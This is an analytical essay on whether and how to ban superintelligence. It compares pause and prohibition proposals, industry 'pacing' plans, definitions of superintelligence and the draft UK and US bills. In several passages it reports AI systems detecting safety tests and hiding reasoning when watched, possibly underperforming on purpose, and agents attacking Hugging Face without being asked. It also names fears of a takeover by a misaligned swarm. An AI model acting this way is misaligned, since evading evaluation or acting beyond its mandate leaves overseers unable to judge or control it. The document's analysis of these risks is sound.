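Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, told Friedman that countries should prohibit superintelligence, restrict the technologies that lead to it and negotiate an international agreement to halt it everywhere. By September 2026 he was openly campaigning for such a law. He cited Alex Sobel's bill in the Commons as a sign of growing political momentum, and ControlAI had shared its own draft bill with Republican and Democratic offices in Congress. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were by then calling for the industry to pace AI development, but Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower route to superintelligence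 would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction.

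## How does prohibiting superintelligence differ from pausing AI development?

A pause temporarily stops work that AI companies are already doing, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence prevents the development of something nobody has built yet. FLI called for a pause in March 2023 and a prohibition in October 2025, and the two texts differ on almost every point that would matter to a legislator.

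| | Pause (2023 letter) | Prohibition (2025 statement) |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| When it takes effect | Immediately | When work counts as developing superintelligence, a point nobody has fixed |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | No set term |
| What ends it | The end of the term, unless somebody extends it | A decision to lift it, after scientific consensus and public buy-in |
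| What stays legal | Using existing models and training systems up to GPT-4's level | All AI short of superintelligence |

Prohibiting superintelligence is difficult mainly because nobody knows in advance whether a particular model will lead to it. A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 is easier to apply, because a laboratory knows roughly whether its next model will exceed that limit.

### FLI's 2023 letter

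FLI published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

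The letter has since lost favor even among people who worry about the same dangers. Mowshowitz thought it deeply flawed and declined to sign, but was at first glad that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad. He thinks the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's better statement two months later. He also complains that opponents have used it ever since to mock people who raise the dangers of future systems, claiming that these people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now.

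Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Claude could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and twelve-hour tasks by April 2026. But a slowdown in 2023 could also have given people time to prepare the inspectors, measurements and agreements needed for a pause that outsiders can verify. These take years to prepare, and in July 2026 employees of the leading companies complained that the world still lacked such tools.

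FLI's 2025 statement dropped the time limit, the comparison with GPT-4 and the appeal to laboratories. It kept only the 2023 letter's general principle that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. FLI made this principle a condition for lifting a ban, tightened it by requiring scientific consensus, and added public consent. The new wording also shifts the burden of persuasion to the people who want to build superintelligence, whereas supporters of the 2023 pause would have had to win their argument again after six months.

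### Which demand is stronger?

The main argument for a ban over a pause is that work on useful AI can continue. Miotti calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, and says ControlAI's draft bill would let such work continue instead of "pacing" all of it. A ban also has no expiry date for companies to plan around. During a six-month pause, they could keep buying chips and designing models, then start larger training runs the day it ended.

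The first of these advantages is smaller than it looks, because a pause would also leave much useful AI alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that governments could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's models exactly as before. Businesses would still find new uses for them, and researchers could still study them. She observes that people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture someone shutting down ChatGPT instead. A pause would forgo whatever the next models would have added, which could be a lot, but a patient who relies on an existing medical system would not lose it.

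The main argument against a ban is that it might not forbid anything until it is too late. Mowshowitz told critics that a reasonable ban might hardly affect AI development for years, which gives this objection some basis. Such a ban would work only if someone recognized when development had reached the point where it should apply.

A law that takes effect when a system becomes too capable would depend on testers noticing, and recent experience gives little confidence that they would. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. They were examining Astra's behaviour rather than its distance from superintelligence, but the law would rely on tests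 of the same general kind, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

### Where a ban turns into a pause

Mowshowitz reads the ban as covering acts with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. Applying this to a training run means estimating that chance before the run starts. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator's best guess is 1,000 times the compute of today's largest run. She gives roughly two-to-one odds that the true requirement is within a factor of ten of her guess, in either direction. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a run with only about five times the compute of today's largest would have a 1% chance of producing superintelligence.

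If the regulator is less sure, and gives the same odds to a range of a factor of 100 either way, the chance reaches 1% before runs are one and a half times as large as today's. A stricter standard would also stop runs sooner. At Tegmark's figure for nuclear reactors, one in 10,000, even the more confident regulator would have to stop runs only about 5% larger than today's. So the less anyone knows about how large a run would produce superintelligence, the sooner a ban on developing it would halt ordinary frontier training.

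The rule's effect depends on the forecast. Someone like Sriram Krishnan, who did not expect even AGI any time soon, would put the best guess of the compute needed for superintelligence much higher, or deny that more compute leads to superintelligence at all. On his estimate, the same rule might stop nothing for a decade. Two legislators could therefore vote for identical wording, one believing it would pause the industry immediately and the other believing it would barely affect the industry.

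Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty, described earlier, would in practice pause frontier training. It would limit training compute to a hundredth of that used in the largest runs of 2025. This is stricter than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4 above the treaty's limit. Unlike an ordinary pause, the treaty's limit would have no set end date.

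Some American politicians now ask for both a pause and a ban. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The bill from Sanders and Casar has the same two parts. Combining them makes sense if the pause covers the period when nobody can say how close superintelligence is, and the ban remains afterward.

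### The industry's own proposals

Companies that had ignored the 2023 letter began proposing slowdowns themselves in 2026. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic suggested temporarily slowing frontier development because AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, told reporters that the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. He called the suggestion "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a stock market listing.

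The employees' letter, titled "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of SSI. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. Sutskever, whose company exists only to build superintelligence, could sign without contradicting himself, because developing a way to slow down does not commit anyone to using it.

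The signatories wanted government help because each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025, when it changed its safety framework to allow it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The US government could already delay finished products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. The signatories wanted a way to control the pace of development before there is a product to withhold, which is harder.

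Amodei went further in his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

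- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

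Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait. Even if training took no time, a new model could help build the next at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, and at most four to six times with a wait of 60 to 90 days. But the rule would not limit how much more capable each model could be than the last.

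Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The same critic accepts that there was some delay, because the company disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI had also stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. These delays were short, but they show that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly, regardless of what it says about its rivals.

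### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people's own abilities grew. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

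To decide where the thresholds lie, they favoured perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten possible next words has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

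Perplexity is currently a poor basis for a legal limit. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI released its own scores over time to encourage a shared measure, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from internal code. No particular perplexity corresponds to human intelligence either, which is a problem because OpenAI defines the limit relative to people.

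At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki urged developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. The idea resembles a safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

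Of the industry's proposals, this one comes closest to FLI's conditions. OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. FLI's signatories also want evidence that superintelligence can be controlled and a say for the public.

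But OpenAI's limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people would still let companies build some superintelligence, and OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". FLI would forbid superintelligence of any degree, so a system within OpenAI's limit could still violate FLI's ban. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Would slowing down reduce the danger?

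Miotti's September objection to pacing also applies to the two November proposals. If no one could control superintelligence, reaching it two years later would only postpone the disaster. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban it at home and use their leverage over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it.

Amodei replies that the risk is not fixed. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and thinks the outcome depends on how carefully people build the technology. In his view, today's models, unlike those of 2023, are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a distinction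 that is useful here, between progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Restraint can make the eventual system safer if safety and risk evaluation improve in the meantime.

Miotti was wrong to say that slowing down "would do nothing". That would be true only if no amount of extra research could make superintelligence controllable, in which case the safety condition in FLI's statement could never be met. A slowdown would also help his campaign, since governments need time to negotiate an international ban.

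Amodei's September plan would not oblige companies to stop short of superintelligence if alignment remained unsolved after the extra year or two. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei expects to discover this in time. FLI's prohibition would not depend on a company reaching that conclusion about its own product.

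Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Such a pause would address the worry about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons. If Amodei would support it, he and the signatories disagree mainly about whether countries can trust one another to stop, and if not, about whether anyone should be building superintelligence now.

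## Can superintelligence be defined precisely enough to prohibit?

Legislators would have to define superintelligence before anyone could be prosecuted for building it, even though campaigners can oppose it without an exact definition. Developers would need to be able to tell from the definition what is prohibited before they start a training run, because they commit money and staff long before they see the result. Officials would need to be able to apply it before a system exists, because FLI wants to ban development as well as release. The definition should also cover the systems people fear without covering a great many others.

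A definition can do well on one of these points and badly on the rest. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as any AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a threshold an auditor could check. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this kind of test because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The profit test also couldn't be applied until the product was on sale.

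### Definitions since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the first influential definition in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He favoured building one, and opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early.

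The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened Good's requirement that a machine surpass humans in "all" intellectual activities. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence* defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Most writers now repeat the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Hendrycks and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, adopted it in October 2025. That same month, Tegmark's own institute published a different definition, which requires AI to significantly outperform *all* humans on essentially all cognitive *tasks*.

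The small change from "domains of interest" to "tasks" makes the word "essentially" necessary. A careful player never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can significantly outperform people at it. Without "essentially", FLI's proposed ban would apply only to machines that could do so, and no such machine is possible.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) defines superintelligence by economically valuable activities as well as cognitive tasks, and requires only that AI agents "generally outperform humans" at both. This lower bar suits a paper about how such agents would sign contracts, use courts and eventually help to write laws.

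All these writers were describing an idea, not drafting a criminal offence. Scher and colleagues did both and used a different definition for each. They define superintelligence in their introduction as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but in their draft treaty they define it by whether it could destroy humanity.

### An uneven system and the statement's wording

Comparing a system with people is the most obvious way to draw the line, and the 2025 statement does so. The comparison is awkward because AI systems have such uneven abilities. Imagine one that surpasses every living mathematician at mathematics but is worse than an average worker at some long practical jobs, such as managing a building project for a year. Suppose that a regulator tests it on 100 kinds of cognitive task and gets these results:

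- On 70 of them, including all the mathematics, it beats the best person in the world by a wide margin.
- On 22, it beats the best person narrowly and everyone else easily.
- On 5, it loses to the best specialist but easily beats everyone else.
- On 3, all of them long practical jobs, an average worker does better.

Suppose too that each of the 27 tasks in the middle two groups has a different champion.

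The regulator's first difficulty is the phrase "all humans". She could go task by task, counting those on which the system beats the best person in the world, and get 92. Or she could go person by person, asking on how many tasks the system beats each individual. Its toughest opponent is a specialist who wins at her own subject and at the three practical jobs, so the system beats everybody on at least 96 tasks. Written out, the two readings differ only in the order of their parts:

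- Task by task: for essentially all tasks, for every person, the system does better.
- Person by person: for every person, for essentially all tasks, the system does better.

FLI's wording allows a regulator to count person by person or task by task. She must also choose a percentage for "essentially all". At 95%, the system is superintelligent if she counts person by person but legal if she counts task by task. At 90% it meets the definition under both methods, and at 99% under neither.

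The word "significantly" widens the gap between the two totals. If only wide margins count, the task-by-task total drops from 92 to 70, while the person-by-person total stays at 96 or more because even a champion comes close to the system in only one subject.

| How the regulator counts | Tasks won out of 100 | Superintelligent at 90%? | Superintelligent at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the best person at each task | 92 | Yes | No |
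| The same, wide margins only | 70 | No | No |
| Against each person in turn | At least 96 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, wide margins only | At least 96 | Yes | Yes |

The list of tasks matters as much as the wording. If the regulator split the three practical jobs into twelve separate trades, the system would beat its toughest opponent on 96 of 109 tasks, or 88%. It would then fall short of the 90% mark on every count, with no change to its code.

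A developer could also stay within the law by leaving a few harmless weaknesses in place. The system above might be superhuman at hacking and weapons design but bad at construction work. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the statement to mean systems that can out-think people in every strategic domain, such as persuasion, hacking, research and politics. His reading deals with the loophole, but it replaces FLI's "essentially all cognitive tasks" with a shorter list of his own.

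### Measuring general ability

A regulator would need real tests instead of these invented figures. Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to supply some for AGI, which they define as AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

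GPT-5's total score hides an uneven profile much like the imaginary system's. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Developers compensate by giving a model huge amounts of text to work with at once. The researchers regard this as an expensive workaround that makes models seem more general than they are and fails on tasks lasting days or weeks.

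The equal weights are debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system should be called generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. A system with no lasting memory and perfect marks elsewhere would score 90%. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, would give both that system and GPT-5 a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a single total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. That is good scientific practice, but a court would still have to decide whether a given system meets the definition.

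The maximum score on their scale is also too low for a law on superintelligence. The scale measures what well-educated individuals can commonly do, so a system that far surpassed them would score 100%, the same as one that only matched them. And because people can grade the tasks by hand, two honest graders could give the same system different scores. Such differences hardly matter in research, but they would matter a great deal if a company's right to operate depended on the score.

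Researchers more often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on the literature about human tests, and usually treat good results across several benchmarks as evidence of it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, is close to saturation because the best models now answer so many of its questions correctly. Once a system has solved nearly everything on a test, the test can no longer measure how far ahead of people the system is.

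Another difficulty is that a model may score much higher on a test with added software than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers often attach search tools to make up for a model's unreliable memory. Suppose a model scores 60% by itself and 95% with these tools. If Parliament banned systems that scored above 90%, the model would be legal by itself and illegal with the tools.

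Tests of long tasks are even weaker. METR, a nonprofit that rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete, warned in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. So nobody could have used METR's tasks to test the imaginary system's year on a building site, even though the legal verdict might depend on it.

### Drawing the line somewhere else

Some definitions are based on what a system could do to people instead of how it compares with them. Alex Sobel and ControlAI took this approach in an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is separate from Sobel's September bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Scher and colleagues set the threshold at the ability to plan and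 carry out the destruction of humanity. Both definitions have the advantage that a dangerous system would not be exempt just because it was bad at some tasks, such as construction work.

But nobody can safely test whether a system meets these definitions. The result would also depend on how well the target was defended. A model that could shut down a small country's power grid might fail against a larger country's, and might fail against the small one too after a year of security work. Sobel's amendment partly avoids this problem because it would give a minister a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down during an emergency, when the minister could judge by actual events. The same wording would be much less useful to a developer trying to work out whether next month's training run was legal.

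Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by having the treaty's parties assume that any developer who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the system could do, which makes the treaty much easier to enforce. But enforcement then depends almost entirely on the limits, and the definition of superintelligence mainly explains why they exist.

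Legislators could instead list the abilities that make a system dangerous and ban any system that has one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such systems that might arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can run a complex cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and one that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) suggests that laws might target unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or the independent formation of goals. Testers can examine each ability separately. A virologist, for example, can judge a model's skill in virology without a theory of intelligence.

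However, a list can cover only the abilities its authors foresee. Most of these entries would not cover a system that could persuade officials to hand over power. Other entries cover too much. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, so a bare ban on self-replication would include them. A ban on unrestricted self-learning might prevent developers from giving an assistant the lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked and that many customers would want. A specialised model that designs pathogens may be worth outlawing, but it would not be superintelligent, and a law against it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligent system. A model might also hide a listed ability from its testers.

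A limit on training compute gives developers the clearest notice of whether it applies to them, because they can estimate how many operations a run will need before starting it. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the US and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is limited because compute measures only what goes into a model, while kilotons measure the explosion itself.

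Better algorithms would also loosen a fixed limit over time. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the limit would allow models with abilities that today require 32 times that much compute. A limit on training compute also doesn't account for what developers add after training, such as search tools, so it would treat a model the same with or without them. A very large model built for a narrow medical purpose could exceed the limit while posing little danger. The draft treaty lets officials grant exemptions for such cases, including for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but each exemption requires the human judgment that the numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

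The remaining approach is to regulate how developers work. Good had already recognized that the ability to design machines would matter more than most other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use "recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. A company knows whether it is using AI this way, and investigators could interview its staff and protect whistleblowers. But a rule based on "without human input" is easy to evade, since a laboratory could pay one employee to approve every experiment its agents proposed. If legislators instead banned AI from doing more than half the research, they would have to decide whether to count hours, lines of code or decisions. That ban would also not cover a superintelligence that human researchers built by themselves.

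Scher and colleagues would let developers use only approved techniques in training runs above a certain size, so that the rule covers methods nobody has invented yet. They worry that a treaty limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to develop some other kind of AI. For the same reason, they define AI very broadly, and they admit their wording may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. Their approach leaves few gaps, but researchers would have to wait for officials to approve each new technique before using it at scale.

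A law could also depend on what developers intend. For example, an international protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A similar rule would be easy to apply to a company that had announced plans for superintelligence, but companies could make it harder to apply by keeping their plans quiet. Scher and colleagues want a stronger rule because one about deliberate design would not stop anyone from creating a superintelligence by accident.

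### Is the term too vague to legislate?

Dean Ball thinks the demand is attractive only while it stays vague. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, doubts that lawmakers could easily define in computational terms how closely a system must resemble a human mind to cross a legal threshold. When peers asked the British government about superintelligence on 26 January 2026, a minister replied that people were still debating how to define it and whether it was achievable, according to Westminster Brief. An imprecise definition could lead US courts to strike down a statute, because they invalidate criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

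Tegmark replied to Ball that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz adds that they had not defined "ban" either. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly defended vague statements of intent, arguing that they show many people care and leave the detailed plans for later. These arguments defend an open letter better than they defend a statute. Ball fairly answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Legislators could settle on an age, and an employer could ask for a birth certificate. No similar document exists for intelligence, and Ball and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

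Competition law is a better precedent for an open standard. In the Sherman Act of 1890, the US Congress made it a crime to restrain trade but did not define restraint of trade. In 1913, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the act was too vague to enforce as criminal law, and judges and regulators have been working out what it means ever since. Laws on medicines likewise require them to be safe and let officials decide what evidence is enough. Vagueness alone is therefore not a reason to reject a prohibition on superintelligence.

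Competition law is a limited precedent because judges refined it through thousands of cases, and the damage was bearable when they wrongly allowed a merger. If the signatories are right about the danger, the first clear case of superintelligence could be catastrophic and leave no later cases from which to refine the standard. Regulators would have to develop it on weaker systems and stop developers well before they reached the level of capability that worries regulators.

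British law on embryo research shows how legislators can draw a workable line. In the Lords exchange, according to Westminster Brief, a peer recalled that the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of embryology in 1982, long before many of the techniques were possible. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The rule works even if nothing decisive happens to an embryo on the fifteenth day, because the limit is early enough to reassure people and anyone can apply it by counting days. Chesterman also points to human cloning and to biological and chemical weapons as areas where countries have drawn red lines. Legislators can define cloning by its procedure and a nerve agent by its chemistry, but for superintelligence they would have to choose a substitute such as compute or automated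 research.

A law could state its purpose in open terms, as FLI did, and forbid specific activities that fall well short of building superintelligence. Developers could follow such a law and courts could enforce it, but it would also ban some systems that were neither superintelligent nor dangerous, as Ball fears. Better drafting could reduce the number of such systems banned, but not to zero, because nobody knows which systems fall just short of superintelligence.

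The definition would also have to be updated as the technology changed. Scher and colleagues give this job to an international technical body. Its director could change the compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council would at first consist of the US and China, and either could veto the change. This arrangement could keep up with fast-moving research, but the rules could change the day after a laboratory began a legal project.

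## What would the British and American bills forbid?

The British and American bills, both introduced in September 2026, define superintelligence in open-ended terms and also forbid things that fall well short of it. The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House).

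| | British bill (draft of May 2026) | American bill (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system superintelligent | Power to defeat or evade the British state | Exceeding people across most domains, or power to destroy or disempower humanity |
| What else it forbids | Improving certain dangerous skills, and automating AI research | Systems with any of six listed traits |
| Training compute | Monitoring, with no limit | A pause above 10²⁵ operations |
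| Heaviest sentence for a person | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and destruction of the system | Dissolution |

The British details discussed here come from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that ControlAI completed in May. The version that Alex Sobel introduced in September seems to be close to it. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote its definition of superintelligence, which differs from the draft's only in having "capability" instead of "capabilities". According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the day before Sobel introduced the bill ControlAI described the same three aims as in the draft, which are to prohibit superintelligence,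 control its precursors and negotiate an international agreement. Sobel's version may differ from the draft on the life term and the detailed clauses, since Pinsent Masons mentions large fines or imprisonment but no maximum sentence.

### Power over the British state

The draft counts anything as an AI system if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Such a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The relevant authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

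The definition also applies whether or not anybody controls the system. When Sobel introduced the bill, he told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool, and could improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The draft doesn't require a system to have any of these traits. A system that could disable the British army would count as superintelligent even if it only ever acted on its owner's orders. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build such a system either.

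"Circumvent" is the weakest of the five verbs, and it lowers the threshold considerably. A specialised hacking system that could break into an intelligence agency's network and steal the names of its agents would arguably circumvent the agency and seriously damage national security, even if it were worse than an ordinary adult at nearly everything else. It would be nowhere near superintelligent under the 2025 statement's definition. A system that surpassed every living mathematician but had no such power would be legal under both bills.

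### Resources, skills and accelerants

Nobody could safely test a system for such power, so most of the draft's practical rules concern precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and "accelerants".

A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to developing superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list compute, defined as the capacity of chips designed mainly to speed up AI, as a precursor resource. The largest suppliers would then have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier who suspected that a customer was committing an offence would have to report it. Unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted and the American bill, the draft sets no limit on how much compute a developer may use.

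Precursor skills are capabilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm to themselves or others, or into acting against public safety, public health or national security
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire staff, infrastructure or other resources
- designing, producing, modifying or procuring dangerous technologies

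In each case the system must be able to do it "independently". A system still meets this condition if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or consists of carrying out the system's instructions.

Some of these skills have ordinary uses. A security firm might want an AI that can break into a client's network on its own, so that the client can repair the weakness before a criminal finds it. The same AI could enter a network without permission, so it would have the first skill. The list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which covers every delivery van. A court might exempt an AI that designs vans because the technology must also present a substantial risk to public safety, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

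The home secretary would have to make regulations to stop developers from improving the four skills by accident. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage other abilities that might transfer to them. Programming would probably be one of these abilities, since it helps with hacking. The home secretary would also have to show Parliament evidence that the precautions were adequate and no more restrictive than the threats required, and review that assessment at least every six months.

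An accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names only one, automated AI research. The home secretary could add other accelerants or further skills if both Houses of Parliament approved.

### Intent, recklessness and life imprisonment

It would be an offence to intentionally do anything designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Under the draft, facilitating includes work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The security firm could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill by improving its network-testing AI. It could not defend itself by showing that it meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the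 work was a by-product of other research.

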